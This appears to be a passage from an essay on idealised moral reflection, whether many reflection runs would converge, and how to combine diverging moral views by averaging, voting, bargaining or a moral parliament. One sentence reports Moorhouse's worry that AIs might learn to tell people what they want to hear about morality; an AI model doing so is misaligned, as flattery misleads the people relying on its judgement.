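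Changing the order or framing of a case may leave people's verdict the same but make them hold it less firmly. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this effect alone is a problem for moral philosophy. In population ethics, for example, a change in wording could decide which of addition, levelling and quality a careful reasoner drops, even if all three still seem plausible to him.

### From minutes to years

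These experiments measure how far one accident of order or wording moves people within a few minutes. What happens over years depends on how much of the movement lasts. Let x be the distance between a reflector's view and the view she would have held without such accidents. Suppose that each day brings a random nudge e of typical size 1, and that she keeps a fraction k of the previous day's displacement:

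$$x_t = k\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

If k is 0.9, the typical displacement is 2.3 nudges after 1,000 days and still 2.3 after a thousand years. If k is exactly 1, displacements don't fade, so the total follows a random walk and typically reaches about 32 nudges after 1,000 days. If k is 1.001, each displacement grows slightly over time, so the total typically reaches about 56 nudges after 1,000 days, and the gap between it and the random walk keeps widening. We can learn about the size of e from the experiments, but almost nothing about k.

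These effects may fade. Wiegmann and his co-authors thought that the disturbing case had to come immediately before the other to have an effect. The philosophers who claimed stable opinions were still swayed by whichever case came first, which suggests that the order in which they had previously met such cases hadn't permanently fixed their verdicts. But years of professional thought hadn't protected them from new order effects either. If a run ended just after a striking example, that example would still be influencing the conclusion. The experimenter could reduce this problem by asking for the reflector's conclusions several times, with the cases in a different order each time.

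An accidental influence on one verdict could compound through principles. Someone who adopts a principle to fit that verdict may judge later cases by it, as the simulated reasoners who never reopen a verdict do. The 2012 result on double effect looked like the first step of this process. It did not recur in 2015, which is the best reason so far to doubt that the process is common, at least after two short cases. The 2015 philosophers' answers about another principle did still depend on which example they had read. Of those who saw Drop, 32 per cent said it was morally better to harm one person face to face, for the sake of several others, than to do so less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw Push.

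A follow-up of the same participants would tell us more than another one-day experiment. If the two groups' answers to the same questions were indistinguishable a month later, the effect would have faded. Researchers could also randomly assign ethics students to read the same texts in different orders, then test them at the end of the course and again some years later. A smaller gap between the groups at the second test would be evidence that the effect fades, while a gap that grew, or spread to questions the course never covered, would be evidence that it compounds, especially if students' principles at the end of the course predicted their later verdicts on new cases.

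Such a study would need about 390 students per reading order to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point gap around an even split, and about 1,560 per order for a 5-point gap. Students in the same seminar would also influence one another, so the effective number of runs would be smaller than the number of students. A gap that disappeared among most students might still persist among those who became philosophers and spent decades defending in print the view they had reached first.

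## What would agreement or disagreement among the runs show?

What an experimenter should conclude from the endpoints of many long runs depends on what she thinks makes a moral view correct. Take the invented pattern in which the outcome of each of the 72 runs depended on the person. The nurse always gave up addition, the monk always gave up levelling, and the other two always gave up quality. A moral realist would find this alarming, because the three endpoints contradict one another, so at most one is true and at least 36 of the runs ended in error. An idealising subjectivist need not be alarmed, because on her view what is valuable may differ from one person to another. The nurse's runs all agree, which suggests a settled answer about what is valuable for the nurse, and the monk's runs suggest a different answer for the monk.

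In another pattern, the order of the claims decided the outcome, and each person reached each of the three endpoints six times. The realist is slightly worse off than before, since at most 24 runs can be right. The subjectivist now has a problem too, because the nurse's idealised selves disagree with one another and nothing about her settles which claim she should give up.

### Agreement, clusters and scatter

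If the runs reach mutually exclusive conclusions, the chance that a randomly picked run is right is at most the share of runs in the largest cluster. That is one in three for three equal clusters, and one in 72 if all 72 runs end in different places. A realist who saw this much disagreement could still believe in a moral truth, but she would have learned that this kind of reflection seldom finds it, and she would have to apply that to her own opinions. She could do better than a random pick only if she could tell good runs from bad ones by something other than their conclusions.

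For a subjectivist, runs can end in different clusters without any of them having gone wrong. Suppose a man loves the feeling of heat in his mouth and doesn't know that chillies and hot soup cause it in different ways. When he finds out, he might keep valuing spiciness, temperature, both or neither, and each would be a consistent extension of what he valued before. If his runs split four ways on this, whatever the clusters have in common is still valuable for him, and there is no answer yet on the rest. If the runs scatter on nearly everything, hardly anything is valuable for him in the subjectivist's sense until he makes some choices himself.

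Someone undecided between the two views can treat the result as evidence about which is true. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident that there is a moral truth that reflection tends to find. She thinks the 72 runs have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing if there is one and a 20 per cent chance if there isn't. If they agree, her confidence should rise to 75 per cent, and if they don't, it should fall to about 33. But if all the reflectors trained at the same seminary and would have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing either way, their agreement shouldn't change her confidence.

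### When agreement is evidence of truth

If a hundred accountants add up the same column and get the same total, the best explanation is that the total is right. If they all used one spreadsheet with a faulty formula, they would still agree, but on a wrong total. Agreement supports a conclusion only when the conclusion's truth helps explain the agreement.

Agreement about everyday matters is usually evidence of truth. As the Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out, people have roughly accurate beliefs about their surroundings because those who didn't were more likely to fall off cliffs or eat poisonous berries. The essay explains moral feeling differently. Norms of fair play helped tribes cooperate, and people who felt that the norms were objectively right kept to them even when they thought nobody was watching, which benefited them when somebody was. This would have worked whether or not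 the norms were true. So if every run ends by condemning the betrayal of friends, a realist can't count that as much support for the condemnation, although it doesn't count against it either.

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine the world's movement toward liberal values in the same way. The movement might be a single wave that could easily have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal societies. Or trade and the fear of war may reward conformity, as when the Mormon church, under heavy pressure from the US government, received a revelation in 1890 that it should prohibit polygamy. None of these explanations requires liberal values to be correct. Modern people's values come from this history, so it is also unsurprising that they think it has gone in the right direction. A footnote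 in the essay quotes Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at him.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two ways moral truth could explain agreement. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or anyone who has a good experience might recognize that it is good. In either case, they would expect aliens and AIs to be drawn to the same view as humans. A realist could therefore widen the range of starting points. If human reflectors agree but simulated aliens don't share their view, human nature is probably the cause. If they all agree, truth is a better explanation, though an idea that is merely very hard to resist might produce the same result.

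Simulated runs could agree perfectly and all miss the moral truth if people perceive it through a special moral sense that AIs lack. A reader raised this possibility in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions about the essay. Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AIs couldn't reason morally as humans do. He did worry that they might learn to tell people what they want to hear, because moral reasoning is much harder to train than skills with plenty of uncontroversial right answers.

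A subjectivist doesn't have to care whether truth explains the agreement. If evolution made every possible version of a mother love her children, that love is still hers. Some causes are harder to accept, such as Carlsmith's imagined idea so seductive that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. A realist can say the idea is false, but if Carlsmith's values are simply whatever those versions value, it isn't clear that he can deny that the idea reflects his own values.

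### Procedures that approve of themselves

The subjectivist therefore needs to say which runs idealise a person and which corrupt her. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her runs will end in egoism if their library includes the novel, and may well end in altruism if it doesn't. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her the truth.

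Accepting a reflection procedure because the person who comes out of it approves of it is too weak a test, since nearly any procedure could pass. In Carlsmith's example, a person brainwashed into loving paperclips could approve of the brainwashing. Similarly, a king choosing a constitution may well choose monarchy, and a majority may well vote for majority rule. The test rules out procedures that people regret having gone through, but it leaves far too many others.

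### Checking the checkers

An outside check looks more promising, and parallel copies seem ideal for it. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with the rule that they can't take any step of reasoning that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a third set of copies to check the second. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

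The total time grows quickly. If the ten copies take a hundred steps, their own thinking takes 10,000 years and checking it takes a million. If each check also involves a hundred steps, checking the checks takes a hundred million years, and that last round is still unchecked.

For a realist, the truth doesn't depend on where the checking stops, so she can stop when the errors another round is likely to catch no longer justify the effort. Anyone who wants the runs only to improve on her present judgement can do the same. But Carlsmith is asking about a definition, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. If the procedure's output is what makes things valuable, the final, unchecked round helps to determine what is valuable, and there seems to be no reason to stop at that round rather than the next. Perhaps beyond some point further checking would never change the conclusion.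 That would solve the problem for one procedure, but someone would still have to say which procedure to extend without limit, or hope that they all reach the same conclusion.

### Who chose the runs?

Whether most runs agree can depend on which runs the experimenter chose to include. Suppose reflectors who study philosophy reach one view and those who study biology reach another. An experimenter who gives 700 of 1,000 reflectors the philosophy library and the rest the biology library will report a 70 per cent majority for the first view, and a colleague who reverses the numbers will report the same majority for the second.

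There is no neutral collection of reflection procedures. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that for any moral view there is a procedure of simply adopting it, so if every procedure counts, every view has supporters. Most people would exclude that kind of procedure, along with brain damage, and would allow moral arguments, but they would disagree about psychedelic mushrooms, stirring music and sermons. They would also disagree about whose reflection matters. The essay asks why the people now on Earth should count but not our ancestors on the savanna, or whatever intelligent creatures might have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived. Animals have emotions and desires but can't take part in a debate, so in a procedure that relies on argument, their interests depend on the sympathy of others.

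Yudkowsky described the same problem with infants. Extrapolating a six-month-old from her mind alone might not produce a human adult, because the plan for becoming one is in her genes and her parents, not her psychology. He preferred to start from all of humanity and let its extrapolated wishes decide such cases, though he acknowledged that choosing to do this is also a decision.

A realist might say the experimenter should choose the most reliable reflectors. Carlsmith discusses one such suggestion, to use the balance between simplicity and intuition that works best in physics and mathematics, where people can check the answers. This makes some sense if ethics also has answers to find. If it doesn't, he sees no reason why a method that is accurate elsewhere should have authority over what people care about. The facts also don't show whether someone should decide when calm or when passionate,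 or which of her feelings are biases.

The reflector could instead choose the procedure she already prefers. But even if her preferences about method don't conflict, it is unclear why they should overrule all her others. If she wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, most people would side with the wish, though both are only desires. But if her favourite method of reflection would lead her to give up something she treasures, she might reasonably blame the method. The experimenter can at least publish the results under several weightings, so readers can see which conclusions hold under all of them.

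### What partial agreement rules out

Yudkowsky did not mind which of several acceptable endpoints the machine reached, and his plan included a rule for runs that agree only in part. He wanted the machine to give much more weight to a "no" from people's future selves than to a "yes", especially when those selves had become hard to understand. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In the same paper he began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the machine's first version, since they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

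Carlsmith also thinks partial agreement is useful. Few of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they can, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to either. He might also reasonably expect any world they would create to be better than the one he would create without further reflection. Partial agreement can even narrow the choice of procedure, since people who can't agree on a voting rule can still agree to reject one that would be a disaster for all of them.

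Carlsmith thinks he would still have to choose even if all the runs agreed. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact to respond to. He adds that a person who tries only to do what she would do with full information will be stuck once she has it, because what she would do in that situation is exactly what she still has to decide. At some point she must make a choice that doesn't copy any further standard. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. Until somebody provides one, a subjectivist who follows him can learn her options from the runs but has little to guide her in choosing among them.

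### Betting on convergence

There is an argument for deferring to reflection whether or not different procedures would lead to the same view. If they would, someone who holds on to her present opinions may miss that view. If they would lead to different views, no endpoint is better than another, so she loses nothing by accepting whichever one she reaches.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objected to this argument in a reply to Carlsmith. He thinks it works only for people whose values are still largely undefined. Consider a woman who has settled, after much thought, on devoting her life to reducing the suffering of animals. She enters an open-ended procedure and comes out caring about a kind of abstract art. If the procedures don't converge, this was an accident, and she has given up something she thought worth fighting for. If p is the probability of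 convergence, G what she would gain by deferring in that case and L what she would lose otherwise, deferring pays only when

$$pG > (1 - p)L$$

The argument for deferring treats L as zero. If L is as large as G, convergence has to be more likely than not.

Gloor's compromise is conservative: it protects the convictions a person doesn't want to risk and uses reflection to work out the parts they are unsure about. For example, someone could insist on remaining an altruist and let reflection settle their population ethics. Carlsmith found it plausible that confident people should be more conservative, though he could imagine very uncertain people making the same choice. Moral realists have a better reason to resist, because if there is a moral truth, a firm conviction may be wrong. Gloor's compromise gives the most protection to the people who are most certain, including those who became certain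 in a cult.

### Should we expect convergence?

The value of p therefore matters, and people disagree widely about it. In a summary of the Forethought essay, MacAskill said he was surprised by how many people expect convergence, including some anti-realists. They think there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the whole world.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement among runs is not enough. They want to know whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think people now agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants as many satisfied preferences as possible both need good health today. With advanced technology, the first might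 choose undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might consider worse than an ordinary life.

Even if moral realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to seem strange, even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would demand large sacrifices. If people can instead believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, they may learn the truth and do nothing about it. If anti-realism is true, reflectors could differ on too many details for agreement to be likely. Two people who both come to want to maximize total pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

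According to a footnote in Forethought's essay, under the random walk two people would on average be ten times as far apart after a hundred times as much reflection. But the distance would level off if strong arguments or shared human feelings exerted even a weak steady pull, as it does when daily nudges fade.

Some people who commented on a draft expected that after reflection they would want others, especially people similar to themselves, to get what those others want. That would bring their goals closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared this to a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will always be best friends, since both people may be very different by the end of their reflection. Another argument for convergence is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which could give reflectors a common target. Moorhouse and MacAskill answered that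 people strongly value some experiences that are unpleasant in other contexts, such as hard exercise and sad films.

The forum post *CEV*, named after Yudkowsky's proposal, also argues that agreement gets harder as extrapolation goes further. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours similarly, but each one's ideal universe might be hell for the others. One reply was that people's ideals differ so much because they are fantasies, and that the differences would shrink if people had accurate beliefs and had to choose between specific situations they might live in. Another was that reflective people would compromise on a joint goal. Such a compromise might produce a shared plan without any convergence in moral views, so it would not be evidence of a moral truth.

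Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless recommend acting mainly as if convergence were broad enough to include aliens and AIs. If almost nobody converged, the best way to promote one's own values might be to seek power. But on their figures, if a person with a billionth of the world's power multiplied it by a hundred, she would achieve only about a millionth of what she could achieve with all of it. They think that if convergence is broad, she could do more good than that by helping humanity survive and make wise decisions. Unlike the argument Gloor attacked, this bet is about which work to do and doesn't require anyone to give up a conviction.

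In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described trusting the future to converge on what is valuable as a coherent position, less tenable than it first appears but "not totally doomed". Another reader disputed the essay's picture of the best future as a small island that humanity is trying to reach. Since the essay expects humanity to miss the island, he preferred to improve the ship, so that society moves reliably toward better parts of the sea. If he is right, an experimenter could be pleased to find that the runs ended in a few clusters, all far better than the present world. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such futures could be wonderful by present standards, but if the best ones are as rare as they think, most of the clusters would still miss most of what the future could be worth.

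## How could diverging results be combined?

Suppose 100 runs have ended in different views, and people still have to decide what to do with a group of uninhabited galaxies. Forty-five runs ended in view 1, which holds that more happy people always make the world better. Thirty-five ended in view 2, which puts untouched nature first, and 20 in view 3, which holds that the quality of the best lives matters most. Option A fills the galaxies with as many happy people as they can hold, option B makes them a permanent nature reserve, and option C gives them to one small, brilliant society. Option M is a compromise, with prosperous cities around some of the stars and the rest left alone. All numbers in this example are invented.

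| View | Runs | A | B | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Each view has its own scale, from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best. The 7 in the first row means that someone who holds view 1 thinks M is as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of B.

If ten points on one scale mattered as much as ten on another, we could average the scores, weighting each view by its number of runs. M would come first with 6.8, ahead of A with 4.5, B with 4.3 and C with 3.95. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method for moral theories with comparable scales, and call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. They consider one person who is unsure which theory is true, and weight each theory by her credence, the probability she gives it. Most work on combining moral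 views starts from such a person. Replacing her credences with shares of runs is an extra step, because view 1 isn't 45 per cent likely to be true just because 45 of 100 runs ended in it.

Averaging also needs an exchange rate between the different views' scales, and the runs don't supply one. If view 3's scale should go up to 50 instead of 10, C would average 11.95 and M 11.6, so the 20 runs in view 3 would outweigh the other 80. Voting and bargaining are attempts to do without an exchange rate.

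### Voting

Under plurality voting, each run votes for its favourite option and the option with the most votes wins. A wins with 45 votes, against 35 for B and 20 for C, although the other 55 runs all rate A as the worst option.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate the same problem with a judge. She is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has 35 per cent credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34 per cent in one that ranks a retrial first and acquittal second, and 31 per cent in one that ranks acquittal first and a retrial second. Under plurality rule, she should convict, even though she is certain that a retrial is at least second best and 65 per cent sure that convicting is the worst option.

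Following the largest cluster of runs is even worse than counting votes for options. Suppose the 45 runs in view 1 split 23 to 22 over a fine point of theory that makes no difference to the galaxies. The largest cluster is now view 2, and the galaxies become a nature reserve. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. If she follows the single theory she finds most likely, she will be an egoist.

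Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. M beats A by 55 runs to 45, B by 65 to 35 and C by 80 to 20. A loses to every other option. An option that beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner, and there isn't always one. If a third of the runs ranked the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each by two to one.

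The Borda count uses each run's whole ranking. An option gets one point from each run for every option that the run ranks below it, so with four options, a run gives three points to its first choice and none to its last.

| Option | From view 1 | From view 2 | From view 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90 | 70 | 40 | 200 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 60 | 140 |
| A | 135 | 0 | 0 | 135 |
| B | 0 | 105 | 20 | 125 |

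MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda count for theories that only rank options. They think Kant's ethics may be one, since it holds that murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. One of the deliberations could easily end in a view like this, which could not be entered in the table of scores.

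### Votes depend on which runs were started

Now suppose the split had been 55, 30 and 15. A has a majority, so it beats every other option, including M, by 55 to 45 in pairwise votes. M still wins the Borda count, by 200 to 165. In general, M wins all its pairwise votes and the Borda count as long as every view has fewer than half the runs. If view 1 has more than half, M loses its pairwise vote against A but still wins the Borda count until view 1 reaches two-thirds of the runs.

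Chance alone could produce the first change. If each independent run has a 45 per cent probability of ending in view 1, a batch of 100 will give view 1 a majority about 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs per batch, this would happen in fewer than one batch in a thousand, so an experimenter worried about chance can do more runs.

More runs don't help if the mixture of starting points decides the result, as it did with the philosophy and biology libraries. Suppose 70 per cent of the reflectors who begin with economics end in view 1, but only 20 per cent of those who begin with history do. With 50 runs of each, about 45 of the 100 end in view 1. With 70 runs starting from economics and 30 from history, about 55 do, and a million runs in the same proportions would only make the experimenter more confident of that majority. In an election, nobody chooses how many voters hold each opinion,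 but here the experimenter chooses the mixture of starting points, so the result of a vote among endpoints partly reflects that choice.

Adding runs that support a moral view can lead to a result that the view ranks lower. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show this with a military commander who has four options, A to D, and five moral views. Her credences can be treated as 16 runs, split 5, 3, 3, 4 and 1 among the views. No option beats all the others in pairwise comparisons, so they use a common tie-breaking rule that picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and D wins. Adding four runs that end in the fifth view, which ranks the options C, D, B, A, changes the winner from D to B, which that view ranks lower. Every voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner (an option that beats each of the others) when there is one has this defect in some cases. MacAskill, Bykvist and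 Ord consider the defect fatal, because stronger support for a view shouldn't produce a result that is worse by that view's own standards.

The Borda count never does this, but its result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the galaxy planners add two variants of A that differ only slightly, in their street plans, and all 100 runs rank both just below A itself. With the original 45, 35 and 20 runs, A now gets 335 points and M gets 310, so A wins. The pairwise vote between A and M doesn't change. Removing options can also change the winner. With 55 runs in view 1, M wins the Borda count among the four options, but if the planners remove B and C, which were never going to win, A beats M by 55 to 45.

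Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count seems to treat each step down a theory's ranking as equally large, even though the theory gives only an order. He proposes a rule based on pairwise defeats and argues that it mostly escapes the objection about added support. For parallel runs, the choice between the two families of rules depends on whether the experimenter trusts her mixture of starting points or her list of options less. She can usually extend or shorten the list afterwards and see whether the winner changes. To change the mixture, she must run more reflections or reweight the old ones, and she can only reweight by features she recorded.

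### Bargaining

Voting with rankings discards the fact that M is worth 7 to view 1 rather than 2.1. Bargaining theory keeps this information without needing an exchange rate. In a bargaining problem, several parties could all gain from an agreement, but they disagree about which agreement is best. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one solution to a bargaining problem satisfies four conditions. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets out these conditions for moral theories. Multiplying one party's scores by a positive number must not change the chosen agreement. No other available agreement may be better for someone and worse for nobody. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the choice.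 Nash's solution is to choose the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to a person's moral theories, with one negotiator for each. Since she doesn't find all theories equally likely, they raise each gain to the power of her credence. With shares of runs instead, the quantity to maximise is

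$$(u_1 - d_1)^{0.45} \times (u_2 - d_2)^{0.35} \times (u_3 - d_3)^{0.20}$$

where u is a view's score for the agreement and d its score at the disagreement point. Splitting a cluster in two makes no difference here, because a gain raised to the power 0.23 and then multiplied by the same gain raised to the power 0.22 is the gain raised to the power 0.45.

Suppose that failure to agree leads to a lottery in which each run has an equal chance of deciding. A then has a 45 per cent chance, B 35 and C 20, so the expected value for View 1 is 0.45 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 4.9.

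| View | Expects from the lottery | Gets from M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6 | 2.6 |

All three negotiators prefer M to the lottery. Each of A, B and C would leave at least one of them worse off than the lottery would, and no lottery over the four options has a higher product than M. With 55, 30 and 15 runs, the solution becomes an 89 per cent chance of M and an 11 per cent chance of A. The bargain therefore moves slightly towards A, whereas the pairwise vote switched from M to A as view 1 passed 50 runs.

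Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a similar fallback without a lottery. They picture a marketplace in which each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources, in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it alone or make contracts. If nobody makes a contract, the resources are divided. View 1's representative would fill 45 per cent of the galaxies, view 2's would reserve 35 per cent, and view 3's would give 20 per cent to its brilliant society. If each view's score is proportional to the share of galaxies used in each way, this division gives the three views exactly the same scores as the lottery (4.9, 4.1 and 3.4), and the representatives would again trade it for M.

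Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor torn between a view on which new happy lives are good and one on which they are bad. Acting separately, the representatives of the two views would give half her money to a fertility charity and half to contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. Both would rather she gave it all to a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria, so they agree to do that. The method works well for things that can be divided, such as money and galaxies. A choice such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley can't be divided, so Kaczmarek and colleagues have to find another starting point for the trade.

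Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were bothered that the Nash solution treats a division of the galaxies and a lottery over them as equally good whenever both give each view the same expected score. Most people who want to split a donation between two causes would not be just as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one. Their wish to spread moral bets is therefore not a reason to favour bargaining, which can rate the coin toss just as highly. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, in which the theories' scales are first adjusted to have the same spread.

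### Who sets the disagreement point?

Suppose that failure to agree means leaving the world as it is, and that people who hold view 1 are already fairly content with it. They score the status quo at 8, while holders of the other two views score it at 0. View 1's negotiator will refuse M, which is worth only 7 to her, and will accept a lottery between A and M only if A's chance is at least a third. The Nash solution is then a 63 per cent chance of A and a 37 per cent chance of M, which gives view 1 an expected 8.9 and the others about 2.6 and 2.2. The runs' conclusions have not changed, and the shares are still 45, 35 and 20.

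When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so no such fact exists and somebody has to pick a disagreement point that gives sensible answers. They consider the worst available score for each theory, the weighted lottery, and a point from outside the problem, such as the status quo, and find none of them clearly right. In the galaxy example, the worst score is 0 for every theory, and both the worst scores and the lottery lead to M.

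Somebody reading 100 reports from simulations is in the position they describe. She can decide the outcome by setting the disagreement point, so the regress over who picks the procedure arises again. She would have less room to favour a view if she fixed the disagreement point before the runs started. Even then, using the status quo as the disagreement point would help whichever views turn out to be favourable to the present world.

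If the endpoints belong to groups of people with their own land and machines, the disagreement point is a fact, determined by how much power each group has. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay expects different moral views to gain by cooperating, and it describes a compromise weighted by power as usually the best anyone can hope for. It doesn't call such a compromise morally right, because the outcome is unfair to the weak, including animals. To learn about morality from the runs, an experimenter would have to keep this kind of power out of the bargain. She can do this with simulations, as long as no simulated group can act on its conclusions before she has read the others.

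### A parliament of runs

The best-known scheme for combining moral views, the moral parliament, mixes voting with bargaining. Bostrom (2009) describes it in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imagined parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism would live mostly for herself. But she might also donate part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues in exchange for the one they care about most.

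Under ordinary majority rule, a party with 51 delegates out of 100 would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord suggest proportional chances voting, in which each delegate votes for one option and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. With one delegate per run and no deals, the galaxy parliament's vote would be the same lottery as before, worth 4.9, 4.1 and 3.4 to the three views. M is better than this lottery for all three, so their delegates have a reason to bargain. Even with 55 of the 100 delegates, view 1's party would expect only 5.8 from the lottery, and it would prefer M until it had about 68. Small parties also have bargaining power, because even a few votes give an option some chance of winning, and the other parties will make concessions to avoid an option they dread.

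A lottery could also pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt Bostrom's proposal that the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes always wins. They admit that a real parliament would see through this, but theirs is imaginary, so they can stipulate what the delegates believe.

That stipulation is much harder to defend for a parliament of runs if the delegates are the reflectors, who may well have read Newberry and Ord during a thousand years of moral philosophy and so know the rule. If view 1 had 45 seats, this would matter little, since the delegates of views 2 and 3 could unite behind M and win by 55 to 45. If view 1 had 55 seats, its delegates would know they could win with A and would vote for it. The experimenter could appoint fresh delegates who know the views but not the rule, or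 work out on paper what such delegates would have agreed. The second option turns the parliament into a bargaining calculation, with the lottery as its disagreement point.

The delegates also need a way to enforce their deals. Under proportional chances, each delegate of view 1 who votes for A instead of M moves one percentage point of probability from an outcome worth 7 by view 1's standards to one worth 10, a gain of 0.03 whatever the others do. If all 45 defect while the others keep their word, view 1 expects 8.35. The other parties have the same incentive, and if everyone defects, they end up with the lottery they all wanted to avoid. A party can also gain by holding out. If the parties of views 1 and 2 agree on M without view 3, view 3's 20 delegates can vote for C and expect 6.8, more than the 6 they would get by joining. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to trade votes and form deals,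 and in an imaginary parliament they could also stipulate that nobody breaks a promise, but real delegates would need a contract or open ballots.

### Acting and forbidding

All the schemes so far end in a choice among A, B, C and M. Yudkowsky's plan would instead act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and it gives a "no" more weight than a "yes". A strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity could offset a slight, muddled one in 60 per cent. The agreement required also depends on how specific the action is, so it takes little agreement to rule out one narrow kind of future but a great deal to steer everyone into one.

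He gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A score of 8 or more counts as clear support, and a score of 2 or less counts as clear opposition. Acting on an option requires clear support from 90 runs, and forbidding it requires clear opposition from 30.

| Option | Clear support | Clear opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 55 | Forbidden |
| B | 35 | 45 | Forbidden |
| C | 20 | 45 | Forbidden |
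| M | 0 | 0 | Neither required nor forbidden |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, nobody may fill the galaxies, seal them off for ever or hand them to the brilliant society. The compromise, M, is permitted, but the machine won't build it because nobody wishes for it. The galaxies stay as they are until people decide. A bargainer will think this wasteful, since every negotiator would have signed up to M. But the rule is meant to find wishes that people share, and a compromise is what people settle for when they don't share one. The rule suits a machine powerful enough to impose its mistakes on everyone much better than it suits a committee that has to spend its budget by a deadline.

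The result depends on the thresholds and on the number of runs from each starting point. If it took 50 opposing runs to forbid an option, only A would be forbidden. With 25 runs in view 1, 50 in view 2 and 25 in view 3, only A would reach the original threshold of 30, because the only runs clearly opposed to B and C are in view 1.

### Fanatical views

A fanatical view gives some option a score so extreme that it dominates the result despite having very few supporters. Averaging does nothing to prevent this. If a single run out of 100 ended in a view on which C is worth a billion points, C would win, whatever the results of the other 99. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. Someone who gives its religion almost no credence may still find that the stakes outweigh every other consideration.

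Rankings don't record the size of scores, so a view can't take over a vote by inflating its scores. The Nash solution's first condition also protects it from simple inflation. Multiplying all of view 3's scores by a billion multiplies every product by the same amount, so M stays in first place.

Bargaining has a different weakness, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out. Suppose 99 runs end in view 1, one ends in view 2, and the only options are A and B. If talks fail, the result is a catastrophe that scores −2,000 on view 1 but only −1 on view 2. The Nash solution is then B, the single run's choice. View 1 gains so much from avoiding the catastrophe that the choice between A and B hardly affects its total gain, but that choice accounts for most of view 2's gain. A party that doesn't mind disaster therefore has a strong bargaining position. The remedy is to avoid a disagreement point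 (the outcome if talks fail) that one party could find tolerable and the others dreadful. The weighted lottery usually meets this requirement because the majority's favourite has the best chance in it.

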